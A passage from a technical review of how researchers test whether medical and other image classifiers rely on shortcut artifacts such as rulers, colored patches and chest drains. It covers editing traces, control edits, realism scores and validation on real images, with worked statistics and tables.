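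The test cut-outs should also come from different patients than those used in the correction, preferably at another clinic, because a cut-out often includes a little of the surrounding skin, along with the color and compression of the original photograph. The images they are pasted into should show new patients as well.

The network might also learn to ignore rulers only when a particular program has pasted them in, so at least part of the test should use another editing tool or photographs of real rulers. Nauta and colleagues did something similar when they erased patches for the correction and pasted them in for the test. Their retrained classifier still reacted strongly to the pasted patches.

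If researchers change everything at once, they can't tell which change mattered. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of adding the changes one at a time. Each gap is the average rise in the predicted probability of malignancy when a ruler is added.

| Ruler in the test | Editing tool | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-out as in the correction | Pasting | 0.30 | 0.01 | 3% |
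| New cut-out, same manufacturer | Pasting | 0.30 | 0.06 | 20% |
| New manufacturers | Pasting | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |
| New manufacturers | Image generator | 0.20 | 0.14 | 70% |

The correction almost eliminates the effect of the first ruler, but 60% of the effect remains with rulers from new manufacturers. Testing only the first ruler would therefore overstate how well the correction works. Switching to an image generator makes little further difference, so the correction's main weakness here is that it works less well on new ruler designs.

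The gap before correction matters because some templates have little effect even on the original network, like some of the watermark texts tested for ImageNet-W. If the original network hardly responded to a new template, a small gap on that template after correction is little evidence that the correction worked.

The number of test templates also limits how certain the result can be. Suppose the 0.15 in the third row is an average over four rulers with gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.32, each measured on 1,000 photographs. Treating the rulers as the sample gives a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.37. Learning how well the correction works on rulers in general would require testing more rulers, because more photographs would only narrow the uncertainty about these four.

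### Exact swaps on UrbanCars

UrbanCars, a dataset from the same group as ImageNet-W, allows edits that leave no visible traces. Each picture combines a car, a background and another object, such as an animal or a street sign. The network must classify the car as urban or country. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time. Alavi stores the parts as separate layers, so a program can swap the background or the object without changing the car.

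The correction, PEEL, measures which swaps change the network's output, checks a sample of them for errors, and retrains the network with the background and object swapped at random. The table shows the results on test images, averaged over three training runs. The flip rates are shares of all test predictions.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, background swapped | 22.9% | 1.0% |
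| Flip rate, object swapped | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy when the parts match as often as in training | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Change in accuracy when background and object both conflict with the car | −61.4 points | +0.5 points |

A low flip rate alone can be misleading when a network uses several shortcuts. Alavi trained another network on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted artifacts. Changing any one of them flipped at most 1.3% of predictions, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. Yet accuracy was zero when all eight conflicted with the label. On UrbanCars, the corrected network also did well when both artifacts conflicted with the car, so its low flip rates can't be explained by one artifact compensating for the other.

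Template leakage is harder to rule out. The correction and the test use the same two swap operations, and it is unclear whether they also use the same background photographs and object cut-outs. If they do, the 1.0% and 0.3% may partly result from that reuse. Even if the pictures are different, they may show the same types of scene, and the network could respond differently to a new type.

These results give no direct evidence of how large the leakage is, because none of the figures compares seen and unseen templates of the same artifact. The closest evidence comes from the cats and dogs experiment, where Alavi corrected the network for only four of the eight artifacts. The correction raised average accuracy from 98.0% to 100% when only some of those four conflicted with the label, but lowered it from 89.7% to 47.3% when only some of the other four did. It had increased the network's reliance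 on the artifacts it didn't cover, and a test limited to the covered ones would have missed this.

A correction may carry over better between templates of one artifact, such as two rulers, than between different artifacts, such as a corner patch and a checkerboard, because the templates have more in common. Corrections can sometimes carry over between different artifacts too. When Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for skin markers alone, the share of the heat map on band-aids fell from 45.5% to 35.0%, although accuracy on images with band-aids rose by only 1.1 points.

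Alavi also tried making the correction with an image generator that repainted parts of the training pictures. On the UrbanCars test images, accuracy in the worst group (the combination of car, background and object with the lowest accuracy) rose from 20.0% to an average of 72.0%, compared with 94.1% after training with exact swaps. Many of the generated edits had failed to change the type of background, so the difference doesn't measure leakage.

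The separate layers would make a cleaner test fairly easy. Researchers could leave some types of scene and object out of the correction, then compare the flip rates from swapping in the omitted types and the included ones. The cars and the editing method would stay the same, so a higher flip rate for the omitted types would suggest that the correction doesn't fully carry over to them, provided that the uncorrected network responds about equally to both.

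## How to separate the artifact's effect from the editing's effect

Most photographs, scans and texts, unlike the layered images in UrbanCars, aren't made of separate parts that can be swapped, so editing them leaves traces. A classifier may respond to those traces as well as to the artifact, and the difference between its predictions before and after the edit doesn't by itself show how much comes from each.

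### Traces of pasting

A pasted object may have a hard outline or be lit from a different side than the rest of the picture. It may be sharper or noisier than its surroundings, or still have the compression pattern of its source photograph. It may sit where a real object never would, and it hides whatever was underneath.

In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) measured how much the outline can matter. They trained a detector, a network that finds particular objects in a photograph, such as one brand of cereal. To make the training images, they cut the objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto indoor scenes. They then tested the detector on real photographs of kitchens. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

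| How they blended the edges | mAP on real photographs |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also changes the lighting | 58.4 |
| Several methods | 72.4 |
| Several methods, with copies of the same scene | 73.7 |

In the last row, copies of a scene differ only in their blending, so the detector can't use the edges to find the object. It scores 7.8 points higher than a detector trained without blending. Dwibedi and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on unblended images focuses on the flaws at the edges and partly ignores what the object looks like.

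An edit can affect the score even when its edges are smooth. Poisson blending smooths the edges too, but it did worse than no blending. The score for a brand of rice fell from 57.7 to 20.7, while the score for a brand of popcorn rose from 59.0 to 73.5. Perhaps the change in lighting altered the colors of some products too much.

This detector was trained on pasted images, so it could learn to detect their edges. The classifier in an artifact test has usually not been trained on pasted images and may respond to the edges much less. Researchers could test this by pasting the same ruler in the same place with several kinds of blending and comparing the predictions. *DeePaste* (2021) describes another kind of blending, which leaves a narrow gap around the pasted object and fills it by inpainting.

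### Traces of erasing

The simplest way to remove an artifact is to cover it with a black box, but the box adds a new object to the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting error missingness bias. They ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with squares of 16 by 16 pixels blacked out. When the squares covered a random half of each picture, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many predictions also changed when they blacked out the least important squares first, so the loss of content can't be the main reason for the changes.

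"Carton" is also the class that ResNet-50 associates with watermarks. Covering the watermarks with black squares to test that shortcut might push the network toward "carton" and hide part of the effect of removing them. Covering a single strip may not do this, since Jain and colleagues blacked out much more of each picture.

Filling the squares with an average or random color caused much the same bias. Blurring them caused less, but the researchers could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after they blurred all of it. A model might therefore still use a blurred ruler as a shortcut.

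With a vision transformer, researchers can remove an artifact without filling in the gap. The network cuts the picture into squares and turns each into a token, so researchers can delete the tokens that cover the artifact. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when they deleted large parts of the picture. The method works only for vision transformers, and it also deletes any skin that shares a square with the artifact.

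Inpainting gives the network something plausible in place of the artifact, but the fill is often too smooth. Suppose a network has to reconstruct pixels $x$ from limited information $z$, and its training penalizes the squared error. Its best answer is the average of all the pixels that would fit, $E[x \mid z]$. By the law of total variance,

$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{Var}(E[x \mid z]) + E[\text{Var}(x \mid z)].$$

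The reconstruction keeps only the first term. It loses the second, which is the variation that $z$ doesn't determine, such as camera noise and fine texture.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, use this argument to explain a trace that extends far beyond the mask. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder produces and then uses to rebuild the whole picture, including the parts outside the mask. Nebioglu and colleagues found that modern autoencoders also lose fine detail, even though they don't minimize squared error alone.

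To measure the trace, they ran detectors of AI-generated images on several versions of the same photographs. The table shows how often one detector, Corvi2023, classified an image as fake.

| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | 91% |
| Inpainted photograph | 89% |
| Inpainted, then original pixels restored inside the mask | 88% |
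| Inpainted, then original pixels restored outside the mask | 11% |
| Inpainted by a method without an autoencoder | 10% |

The detector responded to the rebuilt background and hardly at all to the generated content. Passing an unedited photograph through the autoencoder was enough to trigger it.

Developers train such detectors to notice traces of generation, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a melanoma classifier would do.

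The same problem could affect the edits of Pérez-García and colleagues, who protected the chest drain with a keep mask. Their method restores the drain in the compressed image, and the autoencoder then rebuilds every pixel, including the drain's. Researchers could copy the original pixels back wherever nothing should have changed. This can leave a visible border, although Nebioglu and colleagues found that softening the border made no real difference to their detectors. Alternatively, researchers could pass the unedited image through the autoencoder too, so that both images have the same trace.

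Editing text leaves similar traces. Deleting text can break the grammar. A language model that rewrites an answer regenerates all of it, which removes spelling mistakes just as an autoencoder removes camera noise. Inserting a single word leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so any side effect must come from how the word fits its sentence.

### The gap as a sum

Let $f(a, e)$ be the model's output in logits, where $a$ is 1 if the artifact is present and $e$ is 1 if the image has traces of editing. The artifact effect $A$, the editing effect $E$ and their interaction $I$ are

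$$A = f(1,0) - f(0,0), \qquad E = f(0,1) - f(0,0),$$

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

Injection leaves its traces on the version with the artifact, and removal leaves them on the version without it, so the two gaps are

$$G_{\text{injection}} = f(1,1) - f(0,0) = A + E + I, \qquad G_{\text{removal}} = f(1,0) - f(0,1) = A - E.$$

Here is an invented example with a ruler, in which both edits leave the same traces.

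| | No editing traces | Editing traces |
|---|---|---|
| Without ruler | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| With ruler | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The ruler's own effect is 1.0 and the editing effect is 0.3. The interaction is 0.5, perhaps because a hard outline makes the ruler easier to detect. Pasting the ruler gives a gap of 1.8 and erasing it gives 0.7, although the ruler and model are the same.

Four of the detector results above show a real interaction, though on the scale of percentages. Replacing part of the picture with generated content raised the share of images called fake from 1% to 10% when the background was original, but lowered it from 91% to 89% when the autoencoder had rebuilt the background. The interaction is therefore −2 − 9 = −11 points. The detector already called nearly every rebuilt image fake, so generated content could hardly add to that. (The comparison is rough because the 10% comes from a different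 inpainting method.)

When researchers have tested both directions, they can get a rough estimate of the editing effect without any further experiment. If the interaction is zero and both edits leave the same traces, half the sum of the two gaps is $A$ and half their difference is $E$:

$$\frac{G_{\text{injection}} + G_{\text{removal}}}{2} = A, \qquad \frac{G_{\text{injection}} - G_{\text{removal}}}{2} = E.$$

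The table applies the second formula to the signed gaps from Weng and colleagues at each level of planted bias. These gaps are in probabilities rather than logits.

| Artifact | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | +0.035 | +0.040 | +0.025 |
| Chest drain | +0.015 | +0.045 | +0.090 |
| Pacemaker | +0.015 | −0.055 | −0.070 |

For rulers, the estimate stays about the same regardless of the classifier's bias, which again suggests an editing trace that slightly raises the malignancy score. For drains, the estimate grows with the bias. This fits incomplete removal better than a fixed trace, because the remains of a drain have more effect on a classifier that relies on drains. For pacemakers, the estimate grows in the opposite direction, perhaps because the added pacemakers were less convincing than the real ones. The real images used for adding artifacts also differ from those used for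 removing them, which could explain part of any of these estimates.

### What each control estimates

A control edit repeats the edit without adding or removing the artifact, so it estimates the editing effect $E$. In the invented example, this estimate is 0.3. Adding it to the removal gap of 0.7 gives 1.0, the correct artifact effect. Subtracting it from the injection gap of 1.8 gives 1.5, which is too high because it still includes the interaction.

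The control must leave the same traces as the real edit, and inpainting a random area can't reproduce the rim of color that an erased patch may leave. One solution is to paste a patch into a clean image, erase it, and compare the model's output with its output on the untouched image. Pewton and Yap added and removed dark corners in this way, but they compared pixels rather than predictions over many images. This test may still underestimate the editing's effect, because a pasted patch has a known outline and is easier to erase than a real one.

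Experiments that paste in an artifact need a control for the pasting itself. For a colored patch, researchers could cut a piece of bare skin of the same shape from the photograph the patch came from, and paste that instead. It would have the same noise, sharpness and compression as the patch, but not the color. Its outline would be fainter, though, because it would contrast less with the surrounding skin than the colored patch does.

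A round-trip edit makes both members of the pair pass through the editor. Reber and colleagues rewrote each answer twice and compared the two rewrites, which estimates

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) = A + I.$$

In the invented example this is again 1.5. It equals $A$ only if $I$ is zero, which Reber and colleagues' additive assumption guarantees. They present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can work in principle. They don't claim that the conditions always hold.

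Comparing the second rewrite with the original also provides a separate check for side effects of the rewriting. Both have the same attribute, so perfect rewriting would restore the original rewards. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then reversed it back, ArmoRM's rewards had clearly shifted, which shows that the rewriter had side effects on the reward. If the rewards had not shifted, two side effects could still have cancelled each other.

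A reference model hasn't learned the shortcut, so its gap on the same pairs should consist mostly of $E$ and $I$. Subtracting that gap from the tested model's gap assumes that both models respond equally to the editing. This assumption can fail badly even when the models share an architecture. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, and blacking out squares then changed its predictions much less often than the original model's. They warn that findings about a retrained model may not hold for the original.

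The result also depends on whether researchers subtract absolute or signed gaps. For the pacemaker classifiers of Weng and colleagues, subtracting the balanced classifier's absolute gap from the most biased classifier's gives 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.24, while subtracting the averaged signed gaps gives 0.33 − 0.005 = 0.325. Most of the balanced classifier's absolute gap comes from shifts in both directions. In the biased classifier, these shifts partly cancel because they are added to a much larger shift in one direction, so subtracting the full 0.12 removes too much.

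Classifiers trained on shuffled labels, like those of Rahman and colleagues, give a range of gaps to compare with the tested model's gap. They don't give an estimate of the tested model's own $E$, because a network that never learned to recognize a lesion may be more or less sensitive to a pasted edge than the tested model is.

### The colored patches: what 36.8 points mean

In the experiment of Nauta and colleagues, pasted patches cost the original classifier 69.5 points of sensitivity and the retrained one 32.7. Using the retrained classifier as a reference model gives

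$$69.5 - 32.7 = 36.8 \text{ points}.$$

With 361 images, the 95% interval around the 36.8 points is about ±7 points if the two losses vary independently, and at most about ±10. Chance is therefore a small part of the uncertainty. The larger problem is that the 36.8 points may not measure only the artifact's effect.

Let $S$ be the loss that the shortcut causes in the original classifier, and $P$ the loss from hidden skin and flaws in the pasting. The retrained classifier may have kept some of the shortcut, which causes a loss $L$. It may also lose some sensitivity $N$ because the patches are new to it. The original classifier has no such loss, since it saw thousands of patches during training. If the losses simply add up,

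$$69.5 = S + P_{\text{orig}}, \qquad 32.7 = L + N + P_{\text{retr}},$$

and therefore

$$36.8 = S - L - N + (P_{\text{orig}} - P_{\text{retr}}).$$

If pasting flaws affect both classifiers equally, the shortcut's effect is 36.8 points plus $L$ and $N$. The effect would be 36.8 points if the retrained classifier's whole loss came from pasting flaws, and 69.5 if none of it did. In the second case, 36.8 would understate the shortcut's effect because it subtracts the retrained classifier's reaction to unfamiliar patches, which the original classifier never had.

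With its patch prototypes switched off, PIP-Net lost only 3.6 points on the same pasted images, which suggests that the answer is nearer the upper end. If pasting flaws lowered VGG16's score by about as much, the shortcut would account for about 66 of the 69.5 points, though VGG16 may be more sensitive to pasted edges.

The shortcut could also account for less than 36.8 points. A classifier that has learned to detect patches may detect one more easily if it has a hard outline, which would make $P_{\text{orig}}$ larger than $P_{\text{retr}}$. Losses of sensitivity also aren't additive. If the shortcut and a pasting flaw would each push a cancer's score below the threshold of 0.4, the cancer is still counted as missed only once. Logits would be better suited to this calculation.

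A reference model trained on images in which patches were equally common in both classes would remove the novelty problem, as the balanced classifiers of Weng and colleagues did for pacemakers. But no real malignant image has a patch, so researchers would have to paste patches into training images. They would have to do this in both classes so that the pasted edges didn't predict the label. The reference model might then learn to ignore those edges, and its loss would be weak evidence of how the original classifier responds to them.

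### Why realism scores can't certify an edit

Researchers often report that their edited images look realistic or similar to the originals. One common measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. Another, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares two sets of images. A network trained on ordinary photographs turns each image into a list of features, and

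$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the averages and covariances of the features in each set. Lower is better, and identical sets score 0.

An edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score on both, so an editor that makes smaller changes can score better while removing less of the artifact. Weng and colleagues compared their editor with the older DiME on skin photographs with rulers. Theirs had the better FID (86 versus 122), but it shifted the ruler classifier's confidence by only 0.37, compared with 0.52 for DiME.

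FID also can't show whether an edit changed only the artifact, because it doesn't compare each edited image with its original. A generator that removes the signs of a collapsed lung along with the drain may still produce realistic X-rays of healthy patients.

SSIM compares matching images, but the original is the wrong reference once an artifact has been removed. The right one would be a photograph of the same lesion taken without the patch, which usually doesn't exist. Erasing a patch perfectly would lower the similarity to the original more than erasing half of it. The average SSIM across the image can also stay high when a small filled area looks poor.

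The editing effect depends on the classifier under test, but neither score does. The table compares the average SSIM in the colored-patch study with the two classifiers' absolute prediction gaps.

| Edit | SSIM | Gap, original classifier | Gap, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch erased | 0.899 | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| Patch pasted | 0.911 | 0.462 | 0.206 |

Both classifiers received the same erased images, with the same SSIM, but the original classifier's gap is six times as large. Pasting changed both classifiers' outputs more than erasing did, even though it changed the images slightly less. Most of these gaps may come from the patch rather than from editing flaws, but they still show that the size of a visual change is a poor predictor of the size of the response.

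People can miss a trace that a network detects easily. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 participants recognized 63.8% of the inpainted images as edited and mistook 28.4% of the real photographs for edited ones. The detector Corvi2023 caught 89% of the inpainted images with almost no false alarms. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask, people still recognized 56.2% of the inpainted images but the detector caught only 11%, which shows that it had relied almost entirely on changes outside the mask that most people could barely see.

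Researchers can still use low scores to find edits that went badly wrong. Even when an edit looks good, the editing itself may affect a particular classifier's output, so they have to run that classifier on control edits to check.

### The cases compared

| Artifact | Edit | Control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ink | Drawn on the skin and photographed again | None for the second photograph | Angle, pressure and focus may differ between photographs |
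| Scale bars | Digital overlay | Six designs, but no neutral overlay | Some of the effect could come from any object of that size |
| Black frames | Drawn around the picture | Red circle | A circle covers much less of the picture than a frame |
| Colored patches | Erased and pasted | Random inpainting, inpainting under the patch, retrained classifier | No neutral object pasted; patches new to the retrained classifier |
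| Hospital markers | Swapped between two X-rays | 1,000 random patches | Few random patches resemble a bright letter; few X-rays tested |
| Planted symbols | Digital overlay | Network trained without symbols | Real markers may be harder to learn than planted symbols |
| Pacemakers and drains | Added and removed by a diffusion model | Classifiers trained on balanced data | Incomplete removal; the disease may change too |
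| Drain beside a collapsed lung | Disease erased, drain kept | More robust predictor | The two predictors differ in data and design; other cues remain |
| Watermarks | Digital overlay | Effect on cartons compared with other classes; other texts | Only 50 carton photographs; one position |
| Planted tokens | Inserted into text | Classifier trained without them | It may still react to any strange token |
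| Length and style of answers | Rewritten by a language model | Second rewrite | Side effects may depend on the direction of the rewrite |
| Signs of melanoma | Both images generated | Classifiers trained on one concept or on shuffled labels | Other signs change too; classifiers may respond differently to real skin |
| Backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars | Layers swapped exactly | None needed for editing traces | The correction and the test may share templates |

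## Whether synthetic gaps predict errors on real images with artifacts

Even flawless edits show only how a model responds to edited images, but a hospital needs to know how often the model will be wrong about real patients, such as those whose X-rays show a chest drain but no collapsed lung.

To check whether prediction gaps predict such errors, researchers need to measure both the gap on edited pairs and the error rate on real images in which the artifact conflicts with the label, using the same models. If the gap predicts these errors, models with larger gaps should make more of them. Each model should also tend to misclassify the images whose predictions change most when the artifact is erased.

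The error rate on real images is also an imperfect standard, because images with an artifact usually differ from images without it in other ways.

### A group difference that retraining barely changed

The colored-patch experiment shows that real images can be misleading. Nauta and colleagues measured the specificity of their original and retrained classifiers on three sets of benign images, with the results below.

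| Classifier | With a patch | Same images, patch erased | Never had a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 78.8% | 53.7% |
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.3% | 58.6% |

Let $A$ be 1 for images that really have a patch and 0 for the others. Let $Y^1$ be 1 if the classifier is right about an image when it has a patch, and $Y^0$ be 1 if it is right when the image has none. The difference between the two groups of real images is then

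$$E[Y^1 \mid A=1] - E[Y^0 \mid A=0] = E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid A=1] + \big(E[Y^0 \mid A=1] - E[Y^0 \mid A=0]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the patch's effect on the images that have one, estimated by erasing it. The second is how much easier those images would be even without the patch. The original classifier's 46 points split into 21 and 25, as before, and the retrained classifier's 41.3 points split into 0.6 and 40.7.

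Retraining therefore reduced the effect of erasing by 97% but the group difference by only 11%. Someone with only the unedited images would have concluded that retraining had hardly helped. (It helped less than the 97% suggests, since pasted patches still misled the retrained classifier about malignant images.)

The second term also grew from 25 to 41 points, although the images were the same, because how easy an image is depends on what the classifier has learned. The original classifier could recognize these images by their patches, so training put less pressure on it to learn the other distinguishing features that the retrained classifier had to use.

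The position of the lesion may be one such feature. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) trained a network on skin photographs in which a black box hid the lesion and an average image replaced the background. When they looked for the images that the network treated as most similar, they found a group that had originally contained patches. The patches were no longer visible, but the boxes in these images were all toward the left.

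Traces of inpainting in the benign training images could also explain some of the 41 points, but not most of them unless erasing patches leaves much stronger traces than inpainting random areas does. Inpainting random areas of the never-patched test images raised the model's specificity by only 4.6 points, to 63.2%.

Error counts can also hide a change in how a classifier treats the artifact. Both classifiers were right about 99.9% of the benign images with patches, but their predicted probabilities on those images had a correlation of only 0.52, compared with 0.97 on benign images without patches.

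We have no real images of malignant lesions beside colored patches, so we can't check whether real patches would lower sensitivity as much as pasted ones did. This is the most important comparison for colored patches.

### Chest drains without a collapsed lung

Some hospital X-rays show a drain but no visible collapsed lung. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, and radiologists recorded any drains and the size of any collapse. The researchers tested two networks, including the well-known CheXNet, both trained on public datasets.

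CheXNet had an AUC of 0.765 for collapse of one lung. When only the negative images had a drain, both networks lost the ability to tell positive images from negative ones. When only the positive images had a drain, CheXNet's AUC rose to as much as 0.875 for large collapses.

An AUC near 0.5 in the first comparison suggests that the networks used both the drain and the lung, and that the two cues roughly canceled out. A network that only detected drains would have done far worse than chance, because it would have ranked nearly every negative image above every positive one.

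A second study, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), tested networks that had also learned to outline the edge of the collapsed lung. Algorithm 1 had outlines for 47% of its positive training images, and Algorithm 2 had them for all. The table gives AUCs for detecting collapse of one lung, all calculated with the same 2,302 negative images.

| Network | All positive images | Positive, no drain | Positive, with drain |
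|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.601 | 0.767 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.892 |

The difference between the last two columns is 0.166 for Algorithm 1 and 0.061 for Algorithm 2, which suggests that Algorithm 2 relied less on drains. Little of the difference can come from lungs without drains being less collapsed and so harder to recognize, because the share with a drain was similar for small, medium and large collapses (75%, 78% and 72%).

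Other explanations remain. Patients with drains may have been more seriously ill, with more tubes and other signs of disease. Rueckel and colleagues also warn that some images with drains counted as negative may contain a small remaining collapse that nobody can see on the X-ray. If a network picked up a trace of it, a high score would be correct but would count as an error.

Pérez-García and colleagues got a similar result with X-rays edited to remove the collapsed lung but keep the drain. The classifier that had also learned to outline the disease was right about 81.7% of these images, compared with 17.9% for the biased classifier.

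The results on real X-rays are also a reason not to trust outlining too much. Algorithm 1 had learned to outline collapsed lungs too, yet it lost all ability to separate positive images without drains from negative images with drains. This may be because only about half of its positive training images had outlines. The two studies tested different networks on different patients, so we can't tell from them whether the 81.7% would hold on real X-rays. Pérez-García and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy on edited images may reflect poor edits rather than real-world performance.

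### What 16 real X-rays can show

A direct check would be to run their two classifiers on real X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. Only 16 of the 1,865 images in their test set are of this kind, and they don't report accuracy on those separately.

To see how much such a check could show, suppose a classifier is right about a share $\hat p$ of $n$ images. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, is

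$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Correct out of 16 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 7% to 43% |
| 8 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| 13 | 81% | 57% to 93% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% |

With 16 real images, each one changes the measured accuracy by more than six percentage points. If the classifier's accuracy on real images were 17.9%, the same as on edited images, it should get about three of the 16 right. But any result from zero to five would be consistent with that accuracy, so accuracy on real images could be twice as high without the test detecting it.

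Averaging over several training runs, as Pérez-García and colleagues did, reduces the uncertainty from training but not the uncertainty from having only 16 patients, because the same patients appear in every run.

Sixteen images could still confirm a large difference between two classifiers. Suppose the biased classifier got three right, and the robust one got those three and ten more. If the two were equally good, the chance of all ten disagreements favoring the same classifier would be $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2%. The 16 images could therefore show which classifier is better on real X-rays, but not whether edited images accurately predict how much better it is.

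More real cases may be available in the same dataset. About 1% of its images show a drain without a collapsed lung, or roughly 170 of the 17,240 images in the training, validation and test sets. Most are in the training set, but researchers could test on all of them by using cross-validation. This means training several classifiers, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and testing each classifier on the part it hasn't seen. With 170 images, the interval around an accuracy of 18% would shrink to about ±6 points.

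### Trap sets for skin lesions

Another way to get enough conflicting images is to change how the data is split. Bissoto and colleagues labeled 2,594 skin photographs by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. In the original collection, each artifact was modestly correlated with malignancy. They divided the photographs so that these correlations were stronger in the training set and reversed in the test set, and called the result a trap set. The photographs are real, so they contain no editing traces.

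They also tested the networks on photographs from a separate teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. Some networks had been trained on images with the background replaced by an average image. Others used Learning Not to Learn, which trains extra outputs to detect the artifacts and then adjusts the network's features to make the artifacts harder to detect. The table shows their AUCs.

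| Network | Correction | Trap set | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 |
| Inception-v4 | Background replaced | 0.558 | 0.724 |
| ResNet-152 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| ResNet-18 | Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| ResNet-18 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 |

The uncorrected networks scored at or slightly below chance on the trap set. They had learned something about lesions, since they scored well above chance on the Atlas, but the reversed artifacts canceled it out.

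The two tests rank the networks differently. ResNet-18 with replaced backgrounds had the highest AUC on the trap set and the lowest on the Atlas. Across the six networks, the correlation between the two AUCs, calculated from the published averages, is −0.23. With so few networks, the 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.71, so this is weak evidence of anything except that the two tests aren't interchangeable.

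The results may differ because replacing the background removes useful information along with the artifacts. The Atlas also contains no patches or gel borders, so a network that relies on them would lose little accuracy there. In his later slides, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) similarly reports that making networks robust to artifacts did not make them more robust in general on outside collections. A low error rate on another hospital's images is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on images with conflicting artifacts.

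Results on trap sets don't show how much a network trained on the original mix would rely on the shortcuts, because the trap training set strengthens them. All seven artifacts vary at once, so a low score doesn't show which one is responsible. Choosing melanomas by their artifacts may also select easier or harder cases. Researchers could check this by erasing one artifact at a time from the trap images and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returns.

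### Pen marks in the 2019 ISIC challenge

In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analyzed the 2019 ISIC challenge, in which 64 teams classified 8,238 test images into eight diagnoses or "none of these". They labeled the images for artifacts, including pen marks. The table shows the average share of images that the 25 best algorithms diagnosed correctly.

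| Diagnosis | Without pen marks | With pen marks |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 53% |
| Nevus (mole) | 82% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 84% | 75% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 50% | 8% |
| Actinic keratosis | 53% | 50% |

Bissoto notes that pen marks were more common in training images of basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin. Some of the errors are consistent with the algorithms using pen marks as a shortcut to diagnose basal cell carcinoma. They misdiagnosed 58% of squamous cell carcinomas as basal cell carcinoma when pen marks were present, compared with 17% without them. For melanomas, the rate was 9.8% with pen marks and 3.3% without.

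But the algorithms recognized real basal cell carcinomas less often when pen marks were present. If the marks simply made the algorithms favor that diagnosis, the recognition rate should have risen. This shortcut also doesn't explain why the most common error on marked melanomas was to call them moles (23%, up from 13%). Perhaps doctors tend to mark lesions that are harder to diagnose.

Here the share of moles called melanoma rose only from 7.6% to 9.8%, and the algorithms missed more melanomas. In contrast, when lesions were photographed before and after marking with surgical ink, the ink made a network call many more moles melanoma. The two results are compatible because the networks had learned from different images. But researchers can't use a gap measured on one network to predict the errors of another, since even the direction of the effect may differ.

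The hospital may also account for part of the difference. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (the average over diagnoses) of 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. If pen marks were more common in Barcelona, accuracy would be lower on marked images even if the marks themselves had no effect. The published figures divide the images by pen marks or by source but not by both, so they can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the hospital.

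The algorithms seem to have relied heavily on the source of an image itself as a shortcut. For one part of the Vienna collection, they recognized 99% of the moles but none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of diagnoses from each source.

Some of these groups are very small. The proportions for squamous cell carcinoma with pen marks are consistent with eight images, each classified by 25 algorithms. That makes 200 predictions, but the algorithms learned from the same training data and probably make similar mistakes, so the 8% could be very different for eight other patients.

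### Why the two measures can disagree

Several of these cases suggest why a model with a small gap might still fail on real images, or why one with a large gap might do well. Real artifacts vary more than the templates used for editing, so a test with one template can miss the model's response to other artifacts.

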